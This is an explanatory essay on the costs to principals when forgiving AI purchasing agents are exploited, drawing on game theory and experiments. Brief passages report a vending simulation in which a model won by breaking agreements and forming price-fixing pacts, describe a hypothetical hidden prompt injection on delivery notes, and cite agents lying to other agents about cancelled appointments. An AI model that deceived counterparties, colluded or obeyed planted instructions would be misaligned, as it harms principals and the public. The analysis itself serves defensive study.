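# Who bears the losses when a forgiving AI agent is exploited

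## What it means for an agent to forgive at someone else's expense

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that acts on behalf of a user, firm or state, called its principal. It places orders, writes to suppliers, negotiates prices and pays invoices. Sooner or later the other side of a deal, the counterparty, will appear to break its word. The agent can then retaliate, for instance by withholding payment or taking the business elsewhere, or it can forgive. In game theory, forgiving means only cooperating again after an apparent defection, which is a move that benefits one side at the other's expense. Forgiveness prevents quarrels over accidents, but it also gives a dishonest counterparty a reason to pass off deliberate defections as accidents. The resulting loss usually falls on the principal, who may never have asked for a forgiving agent.

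### A supplier that delivers short

Suppose a chain of cafés buys its coffee through a purchasing agent. Every week the agent orders 500 kilos at €12 a kilo and pays the €6,000 invoice. One week only 470 kilos arrive, and the supplier truthfully blames a torn pallet. The agent pays in full and orders again. Few purchasing managers would object, since €360 is a small price for staying on good terms with a reliable supplier.

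But the supplier has now learned how the agent responds. It deliberately sends too little coffee in the next delivery and blames a faulty scale, then does it again and blames a new driver. The agent accepts each excuse because each is plausible on its own and because the company that trained the model taught it to give others the benefit of the doubt. After ten short deliveries, the cafés have paid €3,600 for coffee they never received. Game theorists call this exploitation because the supplier defects on purpose, expecting the agent to forgive it.

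| Party | Who it is here | Influence on the agent's restraint | Effect of each short delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Shaped the general disposition to overlook apparent wrongs | None, as long as customers keep using the model |
| Deployer | The company that built the purchasing service and sells it to the cafés | Wrote the agent's standing instructions and could have tightened them | None, unless the cafés cancel |
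| Principal | The café chain | Possibly none | Loses €360 |
| Counterparty | The coffee supplier, or an AI agent that sells for it | None, though it can learn to predict the agent | Gains €360 |
| Outsiders | Honest roasters, the supplier's other customers | None | Honest roasters miss out on orders; other customers may be next |

Whether or not the developer is also the deployer, the party with the most influence over the agent's restraint loses nothing directly when a supplier abuses that restraint. The developer may have had respectable reasons for building a patient model. It serves thousands of principals who deal with one another, and patience spares them many pointless disputes. A model that threatens suppliers over a torn pallet would also embarrass the company that made it. The café chain might have made the same choice, perhaps forgiving each supplier at most twice, but nobody asked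 it. Had the chain chosen the level of patience itself and then lost €3,600, it would have made an ordinary business decision that turned out badly.

Companies already give agents this kind of authority. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, where agents make all the business decisions, including which suppliers to use. The counterparty can also be an agent, and a dishonest one. Andon Labs later had three models run competing vending businesses in a simulation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won with a profit of $11,182 after breaking 11 agreements, as Retail Systems reported in *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). One simulation isn't enough to estimate how often agents cheat in real trade, but it does show that a forgiving agent can't rely on other agents being honest.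 Some of the broken agreements were price-fixing pacts, and customers gain when a member of such a pact secretly undercuts it, so outsiders don't always share the victim's view of a defection.

### Retaliation, forgiveness and the prisoner's dilemma

The standard model for such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives the payoffs in euros: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. Applied to the coffee trade (with the payoffs as a scale, unrelated to the price per kilo), the game looks like this:

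| | Cafés cooperate: pay and reorder | Cafés defect: withhold payment |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier cooperates: delivers in full | 3 each | Supplier 0, cafés 5 |
| Supplier defects: delivers short | Supplier 5, cafés 0 | 1 each |

The supplier earns 5 instead of 3 by delivering short if the cafés pay, and 1 instead of 0 if they don't. The cafés face the same payoffs, so both sides defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

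Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, provided neither side knows which round will be the last. (If they knew, each would defect in that round and, expecting this, in the round before, and so on back to the first.) A supplier that expects to sell coffee next month has something to lose by cheating today. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit strategies for a computer tournament of the repeated game. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. A supplier that cheats a tit-for-tat buyer every week earns 5 in the first week and 1 in each week after that.

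If the pallet tears by accident while both sides play tit for tat, the cafés withhold the next payment. The supplier delivers in full that week but responds by delivering short the week after, and the cafés then withhold payment again. The two sides alternate between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by both cooperating. Game theorists call the original accident an error, a term that also covers a cooperative act the other side misreads as defection. A second error can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, which earns each side 1. If errors are rare but never stop, two such players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half alternating, and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average is 2.25, the same as if each chose every move by coin toss.

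Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *g*, the forgiveness rate. It is plain tit for tat when *g* = 0 and never retaliates when *g* = 1. Between two players with the same *g*, a single accidental defection sets off an average of (1 − *g*)/*g* retaliations before one of them forgives, if no further errors occur. That is nine retaliations when *g* is one tenth and two when *g* is one third. In a computer tournament with errors added, generous strategies did well and plain tit for tat did rather poorly.

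Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that when everyone in a population plays the same strategy and errors occur, the strategies that perform best are generally the most forgiving ones, which are also easier to exploit. Axelrod's analysis of his first tournament showed that tit for two tats, a program more lenient than tit for tat because it retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won. It entered the second tournament and finished well behind tit for tat, because some of the new entries could exploit its leniency. A forgiveness rate that is safe among decent partners may be ruinous among others. Above a certain rate, which depends on the payoffs, a counterparty earns more by cheating steadily than by dealing honestly.

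The cafés' purchasing agent behaves as if *g* were 1. Each week the supplier collects 5 and the cafés get 0, and the agent's conduct gives the supplier no reason to stop.

Real trade offers more than two moves. A buyer can ask for a weighing slip or deduct €360 from the invoice long before it drops a supplier. The model treats all of these as "defect", so it is more useful for understanding incentives than for wording a purchasing policy.

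### Hacked, mistaken, outbargained or exploited

The cafés' accountant finds €3,600 missing and cannot tell from the ledger how it went. Several quite different failures would leave the same hole.

Suppose the supplier had printed an instruction on its delivery notes, in white type on white paper, for any AI system reading them to approve the invoice. The agent would then pay because the supplier had slipped it instructions, which is a security failure. The developer can train the model to ignore such text and the deployer can filter it out, and neither gives up anything of value by doing so.

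Or suppose the cafés had told the agent to reject deliveries below 98% of the order, and it had taken this to mean 98% over the whole year. That would be a misunderstanding, which clearer instructions would fix. An agent that keeps no records can hardly forgive a tenth short delivery either, since it has no trace of the other nine. It has lost count, which is a different fault and much easier to fix. In Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office shop under the name Claudius, Anthropic suspected that poor tools had caused much of the trouble in the first phase. For the second, it added a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders.

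Weak bargaining also differs from forgiveness. If the agent agrees to €14 a kilo where other buyers pay €12, and the supplier then delivers every kilo, the cafés have lost money, but nobody has defected and there is nothing to forgive. Much of what people report about gullible agents is closer to this than to forgiveness. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation that does include adversarial suppliers and failed deliveries. But Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, trusted its suppliers too much and in one case paid before it had an order specification. That payment was misplaced trust, since no wrong had yet occurred for the model to overlook. A poor result of this kind therefore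 provides little evidence about what forgiveness costs.

In the first version of the café case, the agent has read the delivery notes correctly, counted the missing kilos, understood its orders and negotiated a fair price. It pays because its developer designed it to give suppliers another chance, so the usual remedies, such as patching a flaw or clarifying an instruction, would do little. Lowering the forgiveness rate would stop the loss, but it would also bring back the quarrel over the pallet that really was torn. The cafés also cannot easily disown the payment, because it may well be theirs under attribution, the legal rule that treats an automated system's actions as those of a particular person.

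A more capable agent would help somewhat. A good buyer would question a pattern of ten mishaps in ten weeks, and an agent that can tell accidents from tricks can forgive only the accidents. But if the supplier knows roughly what triggers suspicion, it can keep its shortfalls just below that level, and an agent that overlooks doubtful cases will keep overlooking these.

A more basic objection to the distinction is that an agent that hands its principal's money to a cheat is failing to serve its principal, so "exploited forgiveness" is just a flattering name for misalignment. I think this is true only when the principal, understanding the odds, would have chosen differently, regardless of the size of the loss. A principal who understood the odds might choose a forgiving agent because it saves more in avoided disputes than it loses to cheats. That agent will still sometimes lose money to a cheat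 while doing exactly what it was supposed to do.

### Serving the principal and cooperating with others

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalise this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game each principal has one agent, and only the agents make moves. Every combination of moves produces one set of payoffs for what the agents in effect pursue and another for what the principals care about. Control concerns how well an agent serves its own principal, and cooperation how well the agents work together. Both can fail through misalignment (the preferences differ) or lack of capability (the players are bad at getting what they prefer). Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four resulting measures are independent, since each can take any value from 0 to 1 in some game even when the other three are held fixed. They also show that perfect control does not guarantee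 a good result. In one of their two-player games, both agents serve their principals perfectly, but the only equilibrium (an outcome from which neither agent gains by changing its own move) leaves the principals with almost none of the welfare they could have had.

An agent can therefore cooperate well but serve its principal badly, or the reverse, so testing one property does not test the other. The café agent's fault, if any, depends on what the agent pursues. In this scheme, an agent's individual capability is the share of its own attainable payoff that it secures against whatever the others do. If the agent pursues the cafés' financial interest, paying a known cheat every week is incompetent. If its training led it to pursue restraint for its own sake, it may be fully competent but misaligned with a principal who only wants coffee.

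In the model, each agent answers to one principal, and there is no developer or deployer with interests of its own. This is an important omission, because in the café case such a company decided how forgiving the agent would be.

It need not have done so out of carelessness or greed. Sourbut and colleagues judge outcomes by the principals' average payoff, and the supplier is a principal too if an agent sells for it. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation averages 3, one-sided exploitation 2.5 and mutual retaliation 1. By that measure, it is much better for a buyer to tolerate a cheating supplier than for the two to retaliate against each other. A developer or regulator who looks at the total therefore has a sound reason to prefer forgiving agents. The cafés have a sound reason to prefer retaliation, because they get 1 when both sides retaliate and 0 when the supplier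 exploits them.

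## Calculating what forgiveness costs the principal

Whether the café chain should want a forgiving agent depends largely on how many of its suppliers are honest. A first estimate needs only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, which are T (5, for defecting against a cooperator), R (3, for mutual cooperation), P (1, for mutual defection) and S (0, for cooperating with a defector). The estimate compares an agent that plays plain tit for tat with one that forgives at rate *g*, in long-running dealings where errors are rare.

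### Honest counterparties and constant cheats

Suppose first that the supplier is honest and plays tit for tat. If the cafés' agent does the same, both sides average the 2.25 a round calculated earlier. Rarer errors don't raise this average, as long as the dealings last long enough for several to occur. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit for tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low error rates. If the agent forgives, retaliation ends quickly, and the average is close to 3 when errors are rare, so forgiveness gains the principal about 0.75 a round.

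Only one side needs to forgive, so if the supplier already does, the cafés gain almost nothing by forgiving too. But if every principal reasoned that way, nobody would forgive.

If the supplier always defects, a tit-for-tat agent gets 1 in each round after the first. A forgiving agent cooperates in a fraction *g* of those rounds and gets 0 in them, so it averages 1 − *g*. At *g* = 1/3 it averages 0.667, a loss of 0.333 a round compared with tit-for-tat.

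Call the share of constant defectors *d*. Forgiving pays when

(1 − *d*) × 0.75 > *d* × *g*, or *d* < 0.75 / (0.75 + *g*).

At *g* = 1/3 the right-hand side is 0.75 / 1.083, or about 69%. Even if two-thirds of suppliers were cheats, a principal would do better by forgiving a third of defections than by forgiving none.

That figure compares forgiving at 1/3 only with never forgiving, so it is easy to misuse. When errors are very rare, the gain from forgiving honest counterparties hardly depends on *g*, but the loss to cheats is proportional to it, so a smaller *g* does better. If *g* is very small, though, retaliation after an error lasts longer. When one move in a hundred is an error, forgiving at 1/3 beats forgiving at 1/10 only if fewer than about 31% of counterparties always defect.

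### The forgiveness rate at which cheating pays

The calculation so far treats the set of cheats as fixed, but a supplier that notices the agent's patience may start cheating. Because generous tit for tat responds only to the other side's last move, the supplier needs to consider just three steady patterns of play.

| Counterparty's pattern | It earns per round | At *g* = 1/3 | At *g* = 1/2 | Principal gets at *g* = 1/2 |
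|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5*g* + (1 − *g*) | 2.33 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Alternates defection and cooperation | (5 + 3*g*) / 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 2 |

The alternating supplier delivers short one week, while the agent still trusts it, and earns 5. The next week it delivers in full and earns 3 if the agent forgives it, which happens with probability *g*, or 0 if the agent retaliates. Its expected earnings over the two weeks are 5 + 3*g*, which is more than the 6 it would earn honestly when *g* is above 1/3. A supplier that cheats every week earns more than an honest one only when *g* is above 1/2.

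With general payoffs, alternation becomes profitable when T + *g*R + (1 − *g*)S > 2R, or *g* > 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Constant defection becomes profitable when *g*T + (1 − *g*)P > R, or *g* > (R − P)/(T − P). The safe limit is the smaller of these two thresholds, here 1/3. Below it, an agent can be generous without making exploitation profitable, as Molander established. At the limit, the supplier earns the same by exploiting the agent as by cooperating, so a careful principal keeps *g* somewhat below it.

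Above the limit, forgiveness can leave the principal worse off than if both agents were unforgiving. At *g* = 1/2, a supplier that adopts the alternating pattern cuts the cafés' average payoff from 3 to 2, which is less than the 2.25 that two unforgiving agents average. The 69% break-even doesn't account for this because it treats *d* as a fixed property of the market, but above the limit *d* depends on *g*.

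Below the limit, some counterparties will cheat anyway. A supplier that is about to close, or can reopen under another name, has no future business to protect. In work described in Discover magazine, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak simulated a population of competing strategies. Defectors nearly drove out everyone else at first. Strict reciprocators close to tit for tat then displaced the defectors, and generous tit for tat spread only afterwards. Sigmund warned against assuming that this outcome is typical. For a principal entering an unfamiliar market, the simulation suggests starting strict and becoming more forgiving once the worst suppliers have gone.

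### Errors, short dealings, stakes and learning

The 69% figure is also based on dealings that never end. Suppose the supplier delivers short by accident. An agent that forgives at once gets 0, then 3 in every later round. One that retaliates against a tit-for-tat supplier alternates between 0 and 5. Their running totals alternate in the lead until the sixth round, when both have 15, and the forgiver stays ahead from the seventh. In a short relationship, the gains from forgiving may never make up for the losses, and most short relationships contain no accident to forgive.

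The table gives the break-even share of constant defectors at *g* = 1/3, assuming that every move has the same chance of going wrong and that honest counterparties play tit for tat.

| Moves that go wrong | Length of the dealings | Forgiving pays if fewer than this share always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Unlimited | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | Unlimited | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | Unlimited | 60% |
| 1 in 8 | Unlimited | 44% |
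| 1 in 100 | 100 rounds | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 rounds | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 rounds | 3% |

Frequent errors reduce the gain because a new accident interrupts cooperation soon after the agent restores it. They also lower the safe limit, because an honest supplier that suffers retaliation for accidents has less to lose by cheating. When one move in twenty goes wrong, the limit is about 0.29.

But the length of the relationship matters far more. A principal that expects ten deliveries from each supplier should hardly ever forgive at this rate unless it has good reason to trust its suppliers.

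Short dealings also lower the limit. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) restates the theorem that a player facing tit for tat can do no better than play tit for tat too, provided that *w* is at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Here *w* is the weight of each round relative to the one before, which can be read as the probability that the dealings continue. With these payoffs the threshold is 2/3. Forgiveness multiplies the chance of retaliation by 1 − *g*, so the condition becomes *w*(1 − *g*) ≥ 2/3. If dealings last ten rounds on average (*w* = 0.9), the limit on *g* falls to 0.26. At five rounds it is 0.17, and at three rounds any forgiveness makes cheating profitable.

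In practice, the two parties rarely have equal stakes. The safe limit depends on what the counterparty gains and loses, while the cost of a forgiven defection depends on what the principal loses. If the supplier earned 5.5 from a successful cheat instead of 5, the limit would drop from 0.33 to 0.17, and at 6 it would be zero. Stakes can also vary from week to week. If the cafés place one order ten times the usual size, cheating on it gains the supplier 20 instead of 2, while retaliation in the next ordinary week takes away at most 3. Even a forgiveness rate of zero wouldn't deter that, so the cafés need some other protection, such as paying for the large order only after weighing it.

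A loss that would bankrupt the principal doesn't belong in an average, because a bankrupt firm never collects the gains from later cooperation that were supposed to make up for it. Lowering *g* is a poor remedy, because an agent with *g* = 1/10 that meets five such occasions still has a 41% chance of forgiving at least one of them. A ceiling on the amount the agent may forgive removes the risk.

A supplier can estimate a forgiveness rate of 1/3 to within roughly 0.1 from about twenty trial defections. At one delivery a week, this would take months and provoke a good deal of retaliation. But if the same agent buys for thousands of principals, sellers can pool their observations and estimate the rate in a day. This is harmless as long as *g* is under the limit, because a supplier that knows the exact rate still earns most by being honest. Above the limit, the agent is protected only while suppliers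 don't know the rate.

### Tournaments and experiments with errors

Real counterparties follow neither tit for tat nor its generous variant exactly, so Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested forgiving strategies against a variety of programs. They added random errors to the environment of Axelrod's second tournament, for which people had submitted 62 programs. They also ran an ecological simulation, in which successful strategies become more common over time. Generous tit for tat did well when the players it met had not adapted to errors.

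Their other successful strategy was contrite tit for tat, which does not respond when the other side retaliates for the agent's own accidental defection. Wu and Axelrod found it even more effective when other players had adapted to errors, and it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. It is hard to exploit because only the agent's own mistakes trigger its leniency, so a counterparty cannot trigger it by defecting. However, a contrite agent facing plain tit for tat can end only the retaliation that began with its own accidental defection. If the supplier's pallet tears, the two still fall into alternating retaliation. For a purchasing agent, contrition means keeping an accurate record of its own late payments and wrong orders, and accepting the consequences.

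Never forgiving did badly even without added errors. Axelrod recalls that a program that retaliated forever after a single defection came 52nd of 62 entries, and last among the 39 that never defected first.

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. After each round, the game continued with the same partner with probability 7/8, so pairings averaged about eight rounds. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but never whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the condition.

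When the benefit was 8, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66% of the time, compared with 42% in a version without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency, and it is the closest thing in their data to *g*. They then estimated which strategies people had used and simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix.

| Strategy | Points per pairing, benefit 8 | Points per pairing, benefit 3 |
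|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 29.67 | 1.53 |
| Tit for tat | 29.01 | 2.40 |
| Always cooperate | 28.13 | −1.25 |
| Always defect | 21.04 | 3.73 |

With the high benefit, an estimated 23% of players always defected, and leniency was still profitable. With the low benefit, the share was only slightly larger, at 29%, but leniency lost money. The biggest change was in the value of cooperation. In the low-benefit condition, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and the safe limit on forgiveness is zero once one allows for the errors and short pairings.

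Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that being "slow to anger and fast to forgive" can be beneficial, and their figures support this, but plain tit for tat provides most of the benefit. In the high-benefit condition, tit for two tats scores 8.63 points more than constant defection, and plain tit for tat scores 7.97 more. The extra patience raises the score by 0.66 points, about 2%. That is roughly what one would expect from pairings of eight rounds, which give a forgiving player little time to recover the points lost by forgiving.

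In the experiment, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned 29.73, slightly more than any strategy people used in that condition. The researchers found no one doing this. The gain was tiny, and since no two players met again after their pairing ended, nobody could study a partner and come back to exploit what they had learned. A supplier that delivers every week can learn how an agent behaves and exploit it on later deliveries. The results are therefore better evidence that forgiveness works among strangers than that it is safe with a counterparty who knows the agent well. The main finding seems solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded.

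### Applying the calculation to real dealings

Nobody at the café chain knows its T, R, P and S, but the same reasoning works in euros. If forgiving saves A euros per week with an honest supplier and loses L euros per week with a cheat, it pays when the share of cheats is below A / (A + L).

Suppose an honest supplier has one accident in fifty weeks, and forgiving it saves the cafés an average of €1,500 in staff time and emergency purchases. Then A is €30. A supplier that always delivers €360 short costs an agent with *g* = 1/3 an extra €120 a week, so the break-even share is 30/150, or 20%. If a quarrel costs only €500, the share falls to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show that the break-even share for an ordinary business can be far below 69%, and that the cost of a quarrel, which few firms measure, can determine whether forgiveness is worthwhile.

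The principal then has to check the limit separately by working out what the supplier gains by delivering short, what it loses when the cafés withhold payment, and how much future business it expects.

| Quantity to estimate | Where the cafés can look | Sign that the estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often honest suppliers fall short by accident | Carriers' damage reports, records of long-trusted suppliers | Shortfalls cluster in a few suppliers instead of spreading across all |
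| Share of suppliers that cheat | Spot checks on weight, experience of other buyers | Losses keep growing although the agent sometimes retaliates |
| Cost of a quarrel | Staff hours, emergency purchases, suppliers lost | Disputes drag on with suppliers who later prove honest |
| Supplier's gain from cheating and loss from retaliation | Its margins, its other customers | Shortfalls rise across many suppliers after *g* goes up |
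| Number of future dealings | Contract length, turnover of suppliers | Shortfalls bunch near the end of contracts |

The cafés can compare how often deliveries fall short in the week after a forgiven shortfall and in the week after a full delivery. A pallet is no more likely to tear after forgiveness than after a full delivery, so if shortfalls are noticeably more frequent after forgiveness, some suppliers are probably responding to it. A supplier using the alternating pattern will instead fall short every second week and deliver in full in between, so the cafés should look at the order of the deliveries as well as the totals.

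A single supplier makes too few deliveries in a year to give a useful estimate of its accident rate. A supplier that has an accident in 2% of weekly deliveries will have about one a year, and a year of records can't distinguish it from a supplier with a 4% rate. To get useful estimates, the chain has to pool data across its suppliers, or its deployer has to pool data across its customers. Direct tests are needed to find out how often counterparties actually exploit forgiving agents.

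Even with rough estimates, an agent can do better than a fixed *g*. Au and Nau, in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, treat the game with errors as a problem of telling accidents from intended defections, and a record of past deliveries can help with this. Suppose 2% of honest deliveries arrive short and one supplier in a hundred always cheats. After a new supplier's first short delivery, the probability that it is a cheat is about 34%. If the second delivery is short too, the probability rises to about 96%. An agent with a constant forgiveness rate treats the two deliveries alike, while one that forgives the first and disputes the second keeps most of the benefit of patience and loses €360 to a constant cheat instead of €3,600.

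The principal can find other mistakes in the records in time to correct them, but the first sign of a ruinous loss is the loss itself. The principal therefore has to decide in advance how much it can afford to lose, and limit what the agent may forgive accordingly.

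## Testing whether a forgiving agent is exploited

The break-even calculation depends on the share of counterparties that will take advantage of a patient agent, which a café chain can't look up. Researchers have measured something close to it, mostly in experiments that test whether people repay an agent that cooperates from the start. People who don't repay it are exploiting its trust rather than its forgiveness, since the agent has nothing to forgive until someone defects. Still, someone who cheats a machine that has just trusted them is unlikely to behave better towards one that has just forgiven them.

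### Cheating a machine that cooperates

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a human or an AI agent. In their trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each pair played once, so nobody had a reputation to protect. The AI's choices imitated those of human players, and the researchers told participants that the system was being developed to reason much as people do.

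Among second players, 55 of 73 shared the points when a human had trusted them, but only 26 of 77 did when an AI had. Distrust can't explain the gap, since 79% had expected a human first player to cooperate and 83% had expected the AI to.

At these rates, a human who trusted the second player earned an average of 53 points, more than the 30 available for ending the game, while an AI that did the same earned 24. Trusting earns more than ending the game only if at least 43% of second players share.

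| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | The same rates among people who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 80% and 35% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 71% and 54% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 73% and 57% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 98% and 91% |

The stag hunt helps to explain why people exploit AI agents. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the other player but earns only half of the 100 points that cooperation would have earned. People who mainly wanted to beat the machine would have defected anyway. The overall difference between cooperation with AI agents and with humans was small enough to be chance, and Karpus and colleagues attribute the drop among people who expected cooperation to their being less sure of that expectation with AI agents. Participants therefore seem to have cared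 more about earning points than about beating the machine. They also reported guilt about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents.

Each point was worth two US cents, so a participant gained 60 cents by cheating in the trust game. A supplier that cheats on a contract could gain far more, but it also risks losing customers and facing legal action. The percentages are therefore a poor predictor of fraud in the coffee trade. They are better evidence that people treat humans and machines differently when everything else is equal.

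That difference varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 600 people in Japan played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma under the same instructions. They cooperated equally with humans and AI agents, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that Japanese participants would exploit machines too, though perhaps less than Americans did. The 604 Americans in the comparison came from the earlier trust and prisoner's dilemma experiments, so the study doesn't replicate the American result.

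The Japanese sample came from an online labour market, was 69% male and had a mean age of 45. Each person made one decision worth at most ¥200. A principal can infer little about Japanese wholesalers from this sample, but it is still evidence against giving every agent the same forgiveness rate based on American experiments.

### Repeated dealings on someone's behalf

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had an artificial agent play on behalf of a human, so participants could not excuse exploiting it on the grounds that nobody would be hurt. In single prisoner's dilemmas, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. When the game was repeated a fixed number of times, they cooperated less with the agent. The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partners to do, to identify those who defected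 while expecting cooperation. Participants were more likely to do this to an artificial agent than to a person.

This is the most direct evidence that agents' cooperativeness causes losses for their principals, and it comes from repeated dealings, where forgiveness matters. Players have the same reason to defect towards the end of a fixed number of rounds whether they face an AI agent or a human, so the fixed length can't explain the difference by itself.

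The result for single games conflicts with the American experiments. The conflict may not mean much for the prisoner's dilemma, where the American difference was 13 percentage points with about 100 people in each group (one-sided *p* = 0.028). An effect of that size can easily disappear in another sample. The 41-point gap in the trust game is too large to dismiss in this way. The second player in that game already knew that the AI had cooperated, while a player in a single prisoner's dilemma can only guess what the AI will do. A supplier that has dealt with the cafés' agent for months is closer to the second player in the trust game.

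Counterparties may treat an agent differently if they know it is an AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in PNAS Nexus in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when AI made another person's decisions, and everyone ended up worse off. Participants behaved normally when they were unsure whether a program was deciding. These results suggest that an agent with the same forgiveness rate could cost its principal more if its emails are signed by an AI.

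Conversation may remove much of the difference. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another participant. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. Participants who faced the model knew it was an AI.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which both sides cooperated |
|---|---|
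| AI, no chat | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 69% |

One conversation before the game raised participants' own rate of cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, although that gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. There was no sign that people treated the AI worse than a human. One weakness is that the sessions with both AI and chat took place in Lancaster, while all the others took place in Birmingham, although Anwar and Georgalos consider the two student populations comparable.

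GPT-5.2 was not a forgiving agent, however. Tit for tat was the strategy that best fit its moves, and it punished defections for longer than humans did. Players earned 37 points for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Someone who always defected against tit for tat would therefore earn about 105 points in an average game, while someone who always cooperated would earn 150.

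Even so, an estimated 40% of the participants who couldn't chat always defected and lost money by it, whether from distrust or because they hadn't worked out how the agent would respond. Chat reduced their share to roughly zero. For a principal, this means that some steady defectors aren't calculating exploiters, and that explaining what the agent will do may get them to cooperate more cheaply than punishing them.

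With these payoffs and this chance of continuing, the safe limit on forgiveness is about 0.56. Honesty would still have been more profitable than defection if the agent had forgiven half of all defections. The experiment does not show what happens above that limit, which is the range that worries principals.

### Fair agents and unconditionally cooperative ones

People may treat an agent worse if they can't provoke it than if it has a visible limit. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in an experiment with 1,152 students in Kunming, Xi'an and Taiyuan, China. One version aimed to help its partner, one to maximise its own payoff, and one to balance its own interest with the common interest while slightly favouring its own. Participants played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each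 with a new partner, after an exchange of four messages.

Only the balanced agents, which the researchers call fair, drew as much cooperation as a human partner. People cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the purely cooperative agents, and less still with the selfish ones. The cooperative agents consistently kept their promises, but participants often broke theirs. Participants facing cooperative agents were split on whether other people would reciprocate or exploit the agents, while those facing fair agents mostly expected others to cooperate.

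Every partner was new, so no agent could retaliate against the person who had cheated it. But each participant met ten agents of the same kind and could learn what that kind would tolerate. A supplier that sells to many customers of one deployer could learn this too. The experiment suggests that unlimited patience may attract cheating even from counterparties who will never meet the same agent again.

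The fair agents' results don't establish that readiness to defect made the difference, because those agents also wrote different messages and reached agreements with participants more often. Wang and colleagues found that human cooperation was highest when agents broke a few promises, but this pattern combines data from agents with three different personas, so other features of the personas could have produced it. A purchasing agent that occasionally broke contracts to seem fair would also expose its principal to lawsuits. The narrower, usable lesson is that an agent should cooperate readily and stop cooperating when the other side does.

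Withholding the information that a partner was a machine changed none of the main findings, unlike in the experiment Petrova describes. Chinese students treated purely cooperative agents worse than they treated humans, so the Japanese result probably doesn't extend to East Asia as a whole.

### Language models that accept excuses

In all these experiments, both sides can see when a defection happens. The cafés' agent has a harder task, because each short delivery comes with an explanation. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such claims in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, where agents scheduled meetings for professors and students. One agent falsely told another that an appointment in its calendar had been cancelled. The deceived agents often believed the claim and deleted or moved the appointment, sometimes after noting that nobody had verified it. In one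 run, the professor's agent instead asked for verification and suggested another time, which took only one message and defeated the lie.

In a second experiment, an agent stalled a group meeting by answering promptly and making excuses for its principal. The meeting often slipped past its intended week. The task hadn't specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone, so polite agents kept accommodating the staller. The cafés' agent has no rule for when to stop accommodating someone either.

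Chugh and colleagues ran each setting ten times, which is enough to show that the failure occurs but not to estimate reliably how often. Even if none of the ten runs had failed, the true failure rate could still be 26%. Honest agents also failed to arrange many of the meetings when no saboteur interfered, so part of the delay would have happened anyway. Lies succeeded more often when every agent ran on GPT-5.4 than when one ran on Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers had refined the lies on the all-GPT-5.4 configuration, so the comparison between models is unfair.

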